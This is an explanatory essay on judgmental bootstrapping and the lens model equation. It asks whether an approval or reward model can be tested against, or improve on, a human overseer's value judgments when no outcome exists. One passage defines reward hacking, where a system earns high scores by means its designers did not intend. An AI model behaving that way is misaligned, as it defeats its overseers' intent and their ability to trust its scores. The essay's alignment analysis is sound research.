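# Testing a model of value judgments when no outcome can check it

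## Models of a judge and the outcomes used to test them

In judgmental bootstrapping, a technique from the psychology of decision making, an analyst fits a statistical model to a person's judgments of many cases and then uses the model in the person's place. Psychologists in the 1960s and early 1970s tried it on clinicians, students and an admissions committee, and they usually found that the model predicted later outcomes, such as a grade average or a diagnosis, better than the person did. AI developers now model human judgments too, but these are judgments about whether an answer is good or an action acceptable. Researchers can't simply repeat the earlier test on these models, because there is no later grade or diagnosis to compare with a person's approval of an action.

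The name "bootstrapping" comes from Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and suggests forecasters who lift themselves by their own bootstraps. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) thinks the name is unfortunate because statisticians also use it for a method of resampling data.

### How the technique works

Take an admissions officer who rates applicants from 1 to 10 after seeing a test score, a grade average and a rating from an interview. These recorded features of a case are its cues. An analyst takes a hundred files that the officer has already rated and runs a regression, which finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings. Suppose the result is

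$$\text{rating} = 5.5 + 1.2\,T + 0.8\,G + 0.2\,I$$

where T, G and I are the test score, grades and interview rating, each measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. A new applicant has a test score one standard deviation above average, grades half a standard deviation below and an interview rating two above. The formula gives 5.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 6.7. The officer might give the same file a 6 before lunch and an 8 after a run of weak applicants. The formula gives 6.7 both times.

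This procedure uses no data on how students later fared. An analyst with good records of past students' success could fit the weights to those records instead, and Armstrong advises doing so wherever such records exist. Such a record is an outcome criterion, meaning a later fact that is observed independently and can be used to score both the judge and the model. Bootstrapping can build the model without an outcome criterion, but testing whether the model is better than the judge requires one.

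A weighted sum can fit the officer's decisions even if he does nothing like this arithmetic in his head. Rorer (1972), in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, programmed a computer to judge applicants by eleven different rules, five of them based on what members of an admissions committee said they did, and then analysed its decisions as though a person had made them. Even when the rule multiplied two cues together, a plain weighted sum correlated .88 with the decisions. The fit was poorer for rules that took the cues one after another, and Rorer warned that the weighted sum would fail if one cue reversed the meaning of another, for example if a committee wanted high grades from rich applicants and low grades from poor ones. In ten years of looking for real cases, he had found good ones only among stock market indicators.

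### Models that beat their judges

Graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois used ten background, aptitude and personality measures to predict other students' first-year grades. Every judge's model predicted the grades better than the judge did. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports an average correlation with the actual grades of .33 for the judges' predictions and .50 for the models'. Lewis Goldberg had found the same advantage for models of 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. Armstrong (2001) listed eleven comparisons of this kind, in which the models were more accurate than the judges in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

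Psychologists had trouble persuading people that a formula fitted to outcomes could outdo an expert. Rorer told an audience of medical educators that most of us still feel we can allow for special circumstances in the individual case. It is even harder to see how a model of the expert could outdo the expert. Its weights come from the expert's own ratings, and it contains no information that the expert lacked and often contains less.

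Dawes offered an explanation in 1971, which he quoted the next year in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). A judge may have valid principles but apply them badly, because tiredness, headaches, boredom and the quality of the last few files push ratings up or down. If these disturbances are not systematically related to the cues, they largely average out when the analyst fits the weights, leaving the judge's policy. This explanation is attractive and would suit models of approval well, since people who make many judgments of approval also get tired.

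### The Oregon admissions study

Dawes's evidence came from his own department's PhD programme. In the spring of 1969 the Oregon faculty rated students who had entered between the autumn of 1964 and the autumn of 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The sample had 111 students, with between five and six raters each on average. Dawes then checked how well the admissions committee's ratings and various formulas predicted the faculty's ratings. The formulas used information from the application file, mainly the score on the Graduate Record Examination, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.

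| Predictor | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's average rating | .19 |
| Linear model of the committee | .25 |
| Regression fitted to the faculty ratings, tested on fresh cases | .38 |
| Random weights with the right signs (average of 10,000 models) | .39 |
| Equal weights | .48 |

The model beat the committee only slightly. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's correlation, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With 23 cases, a correlation of .19 has a standard error of about .2. Armstrong describes the model's correlation as roughly twice the committee's, which does not match Dawes's numbers (it would match the regression on the faculty ratings, so perhaps the two were mixed up). The study alone proves almost nothing about bootstrapping, so the case for the technique has to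 rest on the series of studies with similar results.

The row for random weights comes from models that Dawes had asked a research assistant to build, with weights that had the right sign but were otherwise arbitrary. In the four sets of predictions about students and patients that he examined, these models did about as well as the models of the judges or better, and equal weights did better still. "I was wrong," Dawes wrote of his explanation. He suggested that perhaps the models won only because adding up sensible cues consistently beats human judgment, wherever the weights come from. If so, the judge contributes the choice of cues and the knowledge that higher grades are a good sign, and the finer points of the judge's policy hardly matter. Dawes kept the "perhaps" because he was not quite ready to give up the idea that a model distils the essence of someone's expertise.

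He could discover the mistake only because he had the faculty ratings. Without them, he could have ordered the applicants differently using the committee's weights, random weights or equal weights, but he couldn't have told which ordering was best. He would have had no reason to reject the story about valid principles and bad days, which is plausible and consistent with the committee's own ratings.

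### Outcomes that are also judgments

The faculty ratings were opinions too. Dawes defended them on the ground that the faculty's impressions largely decide what job a student gets, and the raters agreed with one another reasonably well. They had also watched the students for years, while the committee had seen only a file. But the raters and the committee belonged to the same department, and any taste they shared would have raised the correlation between the committee's judgments and the ratings without making those judgments any sounder. Other outcomes in this literature are also judgments, such as the diagnoses in Goldberg's study, which were based on more information.

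The one case in Armstrong's list where models did worse than the judges raises the same issue. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated conscripts on their probability of success, and Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman compared the ratings with the conscripts' disciplinary transgressions, such as desertion, over the following three years. The interviewers' ratings correlated .230 with this record, and the models of the interviewers correlated .216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, which Armstrong would not expect to be related to discipline, so the models applied a rule that was wrong for predicting transgressions more consistently than the interviewers did. Whether an independent soldier is more successful depends on what the army means by success, which a count of transgressions cannot settle.

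Dawes also considered cases with no measurable criterion. He suggested that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like a student's "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and nobody could observe until twenty years after the doctorate. He recommended bootstrapping as one way to get a usable formula for such cases. The technique's main appeal is therefore that it can be used without outcome data, but the evidence for trusting it comes from cases where outcomes were measured. Extrapolating from those cases may be fair for a student's career, because the missing outcome is still a fact about the future and probably resembles the outcomes that researchers have measured.

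The extrapolation is harder to defend when the disagreement is about what matters. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause far worse injuries. Dawes recounts how the psychologists Hammond and Adelman separated the factual questions from the value judgments. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the injury it would cause and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each of these should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it. Tests on a firing range can check whether the experts rated a bullet's penetration correctly, but not whether an attacker's injury should count as much as an officer's safety. Everyone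 accepted the result of the equal weights, but this does not confirm a model's predictions as an observed outcome would.

### The overseer and the approval model

Training on human approval makes an AI system depend on judgments of this second sort. A reward model is a neural network that a developer trains on people's ratings or comparisons of a system's outputs, so that it predicts how people would judge new ones. The developer then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Approval can also apply to single steps of a longer task. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that scores a system's actions by a human's sense of whether they are generally good. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend.

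The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier proposed basing an agent's behaviour entirely on approval. In his *Approval-directed agents*, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal of its own.

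Hugh is the overseer, the person or group whose approval or disapproval the system is meant to follow. Whatever Arthur uses to predict Hugh's ratings is an approval model, and so is a reward model trained on an overseer's judgments. Approval models descend from the regression on the admissions officer's files, though they are usually far more complicated. Christiano's phrase about considering an action at length adds a difficulty that was absent from the admissions case. Hugh will never consider most of Arthur's actions at length, so the model has to predict judgments he never makes, perhaps from quick judgments he did make.

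A developer can measure how closely an approval model matches the overseer by holding back some of the overseer's judgments and checking the model's predictions against them. But a model can match the overseer closely and still be wrong. In a 1917 study that Armstrong describes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A model of a typical expert agreed closely with the experts, but comparing it with the harvest showed that it hardly matched the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

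Judgments of approval have no outcome to check them against, as crop predictions have the harvest. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed methods for measuring how much weight people give to each feature of a choice. They noted that researchers had traditionally thought subjective values could not be checked this way because "no convenient criterion, such as relative frequency, existed". For example, repeated forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain can be checked by counting how often it rained, but there is no similar count for checking someone's judgment that honesty matters more than kindness.

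John and Edwards thought there might be a way around this. They cited a study in which George Huber and colleagues compared models of job seekers' preferences with the jobs the seekers eventually took. Models using weights that the job seekers had stated directly ranked the chosen job first for 18 of 30 people. Bootstrapping models, which were regressions on the job seekers' overall ratings of jobs, did so for only 9. But some people took a job because they could not get the one they wanted, and taking a job is arguably another judgment by the same person. John and Edwards partly accepted that objection, but replied that the choice is more than an opinion because people have to live with the job after the experiment ends. The choice is still evidence of what someone preferred, and that preference may have been mistaken.

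Without an outcome, anyone who wants to score an approval model has to use further judgments, such as the overseer's own on another occasion or those of a group that has studied the case. Judgments used this way are a reference standard, and by that definition the Oregon faculty's ratings were closer to a reference standard than to an outcome. The choice of standard can decide the result before anyone looks at a case. Suppose the overseer disapproves of an action and the approval model, fitted to her earlier judgments, approves of it. If her verdict is the standard, the model is wrong here and wherever else the two differ. Preferring the model's approval to hers would therefore require evidence other than her verdict.

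## What the comparison of model and judge needs from an outcome

That evidence would normally come from an outcome. With later grades or diagnoses on record, an analyst can work out how much accuracy a judge loses by being inconsistent and gains by noticing things that a formula misses. Psychologists do this with the lens model equation, named for Egon Brunswik's idea that a judge sees the world only through cues, as if through a lens. Without an outcome, an analyst can calculate only one of the equation's terms.

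### The lens model equation

Suppose a university knows the first-year grades of every applicant whom the admissions officer rated. The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to find the weights that best reproduce the officer's ratings, as before, and one to find the weights that best predict the grades. The officer's remainder is the gap between the rating he gave and the rating his own model predicts, and a student's remainder is the gap between her grades and the grades the second regression predicts.

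Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used these pieces to break down a judge's accuracy:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between his judgments and the outcome.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between his judgments and the output of his model. It is close to 1 if he sticks closely to a weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues, so it measures how far the file can predict the outcome at all.
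- $G$ is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the applicants whom the officer rated above his own formula also went on to do better than their cues predicted.

The equation is an identity, so it holds however people think. Least-squares regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. The officer's remainder therefore can't correlate with the formula for grades, and the remainder in the students' grades can't correlate with the formula for the officer. The first term comes from the correlation between the two formulas, and the second from the correlation between the two remainders.

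A model of the officer discards his remainder and keeps his formula. Its validity is

$$r_m = G\,R_e$$

and subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model predicts the outcome better than the judge if the first part is larger than the second. The first part is what the model gains by applying the formula the same way every time, and the second is what the judge gains when his departures from the formula are right. Goldberg pointed out two special cases. As $R_s$ approaches 1, the difference between the judge and the model disappears. If $R_e$ is 1, so that a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome perfectly, the model predicts better than any judge who has positive validity but is not perfectly consistent.

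The equation also helps explain Dawes's puzzling result about random weights. Any weighted sum of the cues has a validity of $G$ times $R_e$, with $G$ measured for that set of weights. Random weights with the right signs can therefore be as valid as a judge's weights if they produce an equally high $G$.

An analyst without an outcome still has the files and the ratings, so he can calculate $R_s$. But he cannot run the second regression, and $G$, $R_e$ and $C$ all depend on it.

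### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg applied the equation to data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each of 861 patients as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient also had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about symptoms and attitudes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and sorted the patients into 11 steps from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the signs of psychosis lay in combinations of scores, so a formula that only adds up scores ought to do badly at it.

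The typical psychologist's judgments correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's output correlated .31. The model's correlation was higher than the psychologist's in 25 of the 29 cases (not 26, as is sometimes quoted). The largest difference in a model's favor was .07, and the largest in a psychologist's favor was about .01. Goldberg then fitted the models to some of the patients and tested them on the others. Models fitted to half the patients did better than the psychologists in 86 per cent of these comparisons, and models fitted to a tenth, or 86 patients, did better in 72 per cent.

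The choice of psychologist mattered much more than the choice between a psychologist and his model. The best model had a validity of .43 and the worst .16. Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best judge without using the diagnoses but found no dependable one. $R_s$ was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the group was a better guide, but a limited one. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of the dissenters did either much better or much worse.

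He also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient and treated the average as one more judge. This averaged judge had a validity of .35 and the model fitted to it .33, so modelling did not help. The table gives the terms of the equation for the typical psychologist and the averaged judge, and for the typical psychologist at two of the seven sites.

| | $R_s$ | $G$ | $R_e$ | $C$ | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
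| Typical psychologist, all 861 patients | .77 | .68 | .46 | .08 | .28 | .31 |
| Average of 29 psychologists, all patients | .89 | .72 | .46 | .13 | .35 | .33 |
| Typical psychologist, site with 181 patients | .78 | .24 | .55 | .19 | .20 | .13 |
| Typical psychologist, site with 166 patients | .79 | .50 | .49 | .02 | .20 | .25 |

Psychologists' random errors rarely coincide, so averaging their judgments removes most of this error before anyone fits a model. A model of the average has little random error left to remove, and it still discards whatever the psychologists noticed in common that a weighted sum could not express. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them does, though it takes more work because every judge has to see every case. Similarly, an approval model trained on many people's ratings may be less accurate than the average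 of those ratings, even if it is more accurate than any one person.

The last two rows show that $R_s$ alone is not enough to determine whether judges or their models are more accurate. The same 29 psychologists judged both sets of patients, and their models fitted them about equally well, with an $R_s$ of .78 at one site and .79 at the other. The psychologists were clearly more accurate than their models at the first site, but less accurate at the second. The sites differed in $G$ and $C$, but an analyst without the diagnoses would have seen no difference between the sites.

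### How much insight would reverse the result

Goldberg's totals for the typical psychologist show how sensitive the result is to $C$. The model's gain from consistency is .68 × .46 × (1 − .77), or about .072. The judge's gain from his departures from the model is $C$ × √(1 − .46²) × √(1 − .77²), or about .57$C$. With the observed $C$ of .08, the judge gains about .045, so the model does better by about .03. The two gains are equal when $C$ is about .13, and above that the judge does better.

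For the averaged judge, by contrast, the observed value of $C$ was .13, which is above the break-even value of about .09 for an $R_s$ of .89.

$C$ matters when comparing the model with the judge, because the model's advantage is a small difference between two small quantities and $C$ determines one of them. Yet most researchers would call a correlation of .08 negligible, and one of .13 not much better. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left $C$ out of its analysis because earlier work had put its average at .08. That is reasonable for describing how accurate people are, because $C$ contributes little to the total.

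The difficulty is greater for value judgments, because the thing $C$ measures is itself disputed. Imagine an overseer who rates an AI system's replies to people asking for advice. Her approval model has learned that she likes candour, so it gives a high rating to a blunt, accurate reply to someone whose father has just died. She disapproves of the reply, which makes this a contested case, meaning one where the model's rating differs from the overseer's. She may have seen that candour matters less to someone in grief, or she may have been squeamish or tired. $C$ is positive and perhaps large if her departures from the model tend to be insights, and near zero if they are moods. For the psychologists, Goldberg could look up the diagnoses and calculate the correlation. For the overseer, he would need a list of how good each reply really was, and whoever wrote that list would already have taken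 a side on the contested cases.

Two people can therefore agree on every rating and every cue and still disagree about whether the overseer or the model is better. Suppose, for illustration, that they both accept Goldberg's values for the other terms. One thinks the overseer's exceptions are noise and sets $C$ at 0, which puts the model ahead by .07. The other thinks her exceptions are often wise and sets $C$ at .3, which puts the overseer ahead by about .10. The overseer's ratings are consistent with both views. Asking her to judge the same replies again would show how many of the exceptions she repeats (her retest reliability), but not whether those exceptions are wise, because she could just as easily repeat her mistakes.

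The choice of reference standard sets these numbers. If the standard is the overseer's own verdicts, $C$ equals 1 and no model can beat her. If the standard is a weighted sum of the recorded features, $R_e$ equals 1 and her departures from the model add nothing to her agreement with the standard. The model then beats her if it correlates positively with the standard and she is not perfectly consistent. Assuming that the right values are a weighted sum of whatever the developer happened to record is a strong moral claim, though it can look like a technical convenience.

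### Models that are not weighted sums

Approval models are usually neural networks, and the equation above is about regressions. The argument carries over with a small change. Let $R$ be the held-out fit, which is the correlation between the model's output and the overseer's judgments on cases that the analyst kept out of the fitting. Let $d$ be the correlation between the overseer's departures from the model and the outcome. Then, for any kind of model,

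$$r_a = R\,r_m + d\,\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

The formula requires only that the departures have no correlation with the model's output. The analyst can guarantee this by rescaling the output to fit the judgments as well as possible, which does not change its correlation with anything else. For linear regression, $d$ is simply $C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. The model beats the overseer if

$$d < r_m\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}}$$

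The analyst can again measure $R$ without an outcome, but needs an outcome to measure $r_m$ and $d$. The next table shows what happens as the fit improves when the model's output correlates .5 with the outcome.

| Held-out fit $R$ | Model's lead if the departures are worthless | Value of $d$ above which the overseer wins |
|---|---|---|
| .80 | .10 | .17 |
| .90 | .05 | .11 |
| .99 | .005 | .04 |

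The more closely the model fits the overseer's judgments, the less room it has to improve on them, and the less insight she needs to cancel that improvement. A very high held-out fit is therefore a reason to doubt that the model's judgments could be much better than hers.

A flexible model also changes what the departures contain. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "candour is good except in grief", so the exception shows up as a departure. A neural network with enough examples can learn the exception, which makes the overseer's remaining departures more likely to be noise. But the network can learn her systematic errors just as well, including any prejudice against blunt replies written in poor English. The departures will still reflect information the model was not given, such as something the overseer knows about the person asking, however flexible the model is.

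There is far less evidence about flexible models than about weighted sums. Goldberg describes an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour by a rule in which the three interacted. A weighted sum leaves out such interactions. Even so, one person's judgments after training correlated .84 with the correct answers, while a weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated .89. The experimenters knew every correct answer because they had written the rule.

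### The argument for modelling judges without an outcome

Goldberg proposed his method only for situations where no outcome is available. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. She learns what happened to only some callers, and long afterwards. Suppose her ratings correlate .40 with what callers do. Goldberg asked whether anyone could raise that correlation without collecting data on the callers, and thought that a model of her ratings might.

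He could not test this at the suicide prevention centre, so he used the psychiatric patients and argued that if judges do not beat their models where outcomes are known, it is fair to assume that they would not beat them where outcomes are unknown. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, went further. He combined results from many studies with psychologically plausible assumptions about how the terms of the equation relate to one another, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore argued that analysts could apply it "blindly" where the criterion is missing or vague, and noted that these are exactly the cases where people need it.

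This argument is reasonable for the suicide prevention centre, where the missing outcome is still a fact, as a student's later career is. The equation holds for these callers with some true values of $G$, $R_e$ and $C$, and the values for clinicians who judge psychiatric patients are a fair guide to what those might be.

Even there, a model would copy any mistake in the psychologist's policy, as the model of the corn experts did. Such a mistake lowers $G$ in the equation. $G$ limits the model's validity and can't be measured without the outcome.

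For values, the argument has to cover cases where an outcome may not exist, as well as cases where it is missing. Some philosophers would say that there is a fact about whether the blunt reply was good. The equation then applies to that fact, and every term except $R_s$ is unknown. Others would say that there are only people's judgments. The equation then applies separately to each reference standard and can give a different winner for each. On either view, the evidence from psychiatric diagnoses supports the model only if $C$ is about as small for moral exceptions as it is for clinical hunches. Nobody can check this as Goldberg did for the psychologists.

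### What the reviews of bootstrapping show

We can at least ask whether bootstrapping does as well when the criterion is closer to a value judgment. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) sorted 35 studies, covering 52 tasks and 1,110 linear models, by the kind of criterion used. Across all the tasks, the models' validity was .07 higher than the judges' (95 per cent confidence interval .01 to .13), and the models had the higher validity in 42 tasks.

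| Criterion | Tasks | Model's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (stock prices, temperatures, violent acts) | 33 | .08 | .01 to .14 |
| Test scores | 15 | .07 | −.08 to .21 |
| Subjective (another person's judgment) | 4 | .03 | −.19 to .25 |

The models did best with objective criteria. Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected this, because people should get clearer feedback about objective outcomes and so be harder to beat. After they corrected the averages for unpublished studies, the models' advantage over people was .10 for objective criteria, .02 for subjective ones and −.01 for test scores.

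Four tasks are too few to establish a difference, and the individual tasks give even less support. In one, physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the standard was a single physician's opinion. The models' advantage was .08. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the standard was an expert on the guidelines. The advantage was −.05. The third was Dawes's Oregon study, where the advantage was .06. In the fourth, students guessed which of two bags a run of poker chips had come from, and the standard was a hypothetical "judge". The advantage was .15. Kaufmann and Wittmann weighted each task by the number of judges, so the general practitioners account for more than half of the average. Without the poker-chip task, which has little to do with values, the average is about −.02. The figure for test scores also depends heavily on one experiment,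 in which eight students guessed people's attitude and examination scores. Without that experiment, it falls from .07 to about −.01.

Even a larger set of such studies would not solve the main problem, because moving closer to another person's opinion is an improvement only if that person was right. For heart failure, an autopsy or the patient's later course could in principle show whether the opinion was right.

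*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled a larger body of work, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments (the version published in 2008 has 249 environments). The judges' average validity was .55 and the models' was .64. Most of these were laboratory tasks, and in many the judges had practised beforehand. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded every study without data on the criterion, as well as research on conflict resolution in which each person's judgments served as the criterion for someone else. These exclusions make sense for a study of accuracy, but they leave out the work closest to the case of an overseer's approval.

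Their averages also show that Goldberg's break-even point of .13 is not a constant. With their overall averages for $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ (.81, .79 and .80) in the equation, $C$ would have to exceed roughly .35 for the judge to predict better than the model, and their average $C$ was only .05. The judge is much less likely to beat the model in that kind of environment, where the cues predict the outcome well and judges weight them well. Finding out whether one is in such an environment requires $G$ and $R_e$, which can't be calculated without an outcome.

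The results for experts are less favourable to the models. In the 27 environments with expert judges, $C$ averaged .17 and the model's advantage was .01. In the 200 with novices, $C$ averaged .03 and the advantage was .11. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise lets people bring in elements that a linear model of the judge misses. The size of the contrast is uncertain because many of the laboratory papers did not report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0 for those. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found a smaller advantage over experts (.03) than over novices (.12), but the pattern reversed when they corrected for measurement error, so the direction of the difference is uncertain too. Still, when a developer chooses overseers for their good judgment, their departures from a formula are more likely to reflect something relevant that the formula misses.

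How judges get their cues also matters. In most studies the experimenter gives the judge a list of numbers. In 40 environments where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, $C$ averaged .13 instead of .03, and the model's advantage was .05 instead of .10. Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges used information the investigators did not know about. An overseer who reads a whole conversation before approving a reply is in much the same position if the model of her approval uses only a summary or a fixed set of features.

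They raise a further problem with the measure itself. A correlation penalises errors by the square of their size, regardless of direction, which may not match the harm the errors do in practice. A model could score higher than an overseer under the equation because it followed the right answers more closely over thousands of ordinary replies, and still approve the one reply that she would have stopped.

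### A recent test with temperatures

Researchers test these methods on cases with known answers, even when the methods are designed for cases without them. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, wanted a way to build forecasting models for new domains with no outcome data, such as a company's first shop in a foreign country. They tested it on weather data, which they chose partly because it is so plentiful.

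Hardy and colleagues asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Participants saw no past temperatures for these cities and got no feedback, though some could first look at a model of the temperatures in an American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-degree polynomial, to each person's twelve estimates for each city and compared both the curve and the estimates with the weather records. Theirs is one of the few tests in which the model of the judge is not a weighted sum.

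The curves were more accurate than the people who supplied the estimates. For people who worked alone, the curves reduced the average error of 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit by 0.75 degrees. For those who had seen an American city's temperatures, they reduced the average error of 12.7 degrees by 0.63 degrees. The gain was largest for the southern cities, and there was no clear gain for the American cities. Averaging each estimate with those for the months on either side worked about as well as the polynomial.

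That last result suggests why the method works here. Average temperatures change gradually through the year, so if someone puts April far above both March and May, the April figure is probably a slip and smoothing will correct it. Smoothing cannot help someone who forgets that July is winter in Sydney, because their curve is already smooth but has summer and winter reversed. Hardy and colleagues can tell the two kinds of error apart because they have the recorded temperatures. An overseer's approval may also jump between two cases that look almost the same, for example when one patient agreed to a treatment and the other did not. A model that smooths out that jump is more regular than the overseer, but no records show whether it is more accurate.

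## What it means to judge values better than the overseer

The temperature curves beat the people who supplied the estimates because they came closer to the weather records. Someone who claims that an approval model beats the overseer must also say what the model comes closer to. There are several possible standards, each requiring different evidence, and a model can do better than the overseer by one standard and worse by another.

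Take again the blunt reply to a man whose father has just died. Suppose the overseer gives it 3 out of 10 and her approval model gives it 6. The 6 might be closer than the 3 to any of these:

- Her steady judgment, which is the average rating she would give the reply over many separate occasions.
- Her informed judgment, which is the rating she would give if she knew all the relevant facts.
- Her reflective judgment, which is the rating she would give after thinking at length about the reply, objections to her view and similar cases.
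- An independent right answer, meaning a fact about how good the reply is that does not depend on what she or anyone else thinks, even after reflection.

The winner can change, as in this example with made-up numbers. On most days she would give the reply about 5. But she missed the man's first message, in which he asked for a blunt answer. If she read it, she would give the reply 7. After a week's thought, she might then decide that grieving people rarely want as much bluntness as they ask for, and settle on 4.

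| Standard | Rating | Overseer's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judgment | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Informed judgment | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Reflective judgment | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent right answer | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A developer can estimate her steady judgment by showing her the reply again once she has forgotten it, although this would not remove a prejudice against blunt people. To estimate her informed judgment, someone has to find the man's first message, which is ordinary fact-finding, and then ask her again. Her reflective judgment is harder to estimate because she has to do the reflecting, or someone has to guess where it would lead. She might also have reached a different rating if she had begun the week with different examples. The evidence about an independent right answer consists of moral arguments and people's considered views about cases, which are themselves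 judgments.

Developers do not always say which of these they want. Christiano's Arthur acts on the rating Hugh would give after considering an action at length, so he is aiming at reflective judgment. A reward model trained on quick ratings is, at best, closer to predicting steady judgment.

### When a right answer exists apart from the verdict

On some questions the overseer cannot be wrong. If a company has given her the job of choosing how formal its assistant should sound, the right level of formality is the one she chooses. A model can predict her choice but cannot improve on it. If only her considered choice settles the question, a model could improve on her first reaction by predicting that choice before she makes it, but she would still be the authority.

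In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures by whether there is a separate standard for judging their results, and whether they reliably meet it. Sharing a cake can be an example of perfect procedural justice, because the slices should be equal and having the cutter take the last slice reliably makes them so. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It ought to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence guarantee that result. Fair gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. There is no separate standard for how the money should be divided, and whatever division results from a series of fair bets is fair because the bets were fair.

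A model can be more accurate than the overseer only if her approval works like a trial, where a jury can convict an innocent man and a model of the jury might have acquitted him. If her approval worked like the cake procedure, the model could at best equal her, and if it worked like gambling, there would be nothing for the model to be more accurate about. Rawls added that a pure procedure, such as gambling, makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. Nobody would skip a poker game and hand out the winnings according to a statistician's forecast, however good it was. If people accept an overseer's verdict because she has the right to decide, that reason doesn't extend to a model's prediction of her verdict.

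The lack of an outcome does not show whether a right answer exists. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, list the psychologist Ray Cooksey's reasons for studying judges without an outcome to compare them against. Collecting the outcome may be unethical or illegal, or may take longer than the study lasts. The cases may be invented, or the researchers may care only about whether judges agree. In all of these situations, there may still be a right answer that nobody has recorded. Cooksey's remaining reason is that no definitive answer exists or that nobody can find it, which covers both a trial without witnesses and a poker game.

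### Why approval data cannot separate mistakes from values

Even if an overseer's approval works like a trial, so that she can be wrong, her ratings do not show where she is wrong. Suppose she rates plans for a city's safety budget, and her ratings exactly follow a simple rule that halves the value of preventing an injury for each year of delay. Given a plan that prevents 60 injuries this year and one that prevents 100 next year, she counts the 100 as 50 and approves the first plan.

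She may simply value the present more. Or she may care equally about an injury whenever it happens, but find next year's injuries hard to picture and so underrate them. Let $v$ be the factor by which she really values a benefit less for each year of delay, and $m$ the factor by which her mistakes shrink it further. Her ratings fix only the product:

$$v \times m = 0.5$$

If $v$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 1, she has made no mistake and this year's plan is the right choice by her values. If $v$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.5, or $v$ is 0.8 and $m$ is 0.625, impatience has misled her and she should have chosen next year's plan. All three readings predict the same rating for every possible plan. Another thousand ratings would measure the product of $v$ and $m$, 0.5, more precisely, but they wouldn't determine $v$ and $m$ separately, and neither would a model that reproduced her ratings perfectly.

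Christiano argued that the difficulty remains even with unlimited data. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how the developer could find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of the person would reproduce their mistakes too. To do better than the person, the developer needs an error model, an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano considered this the main part of the problem.

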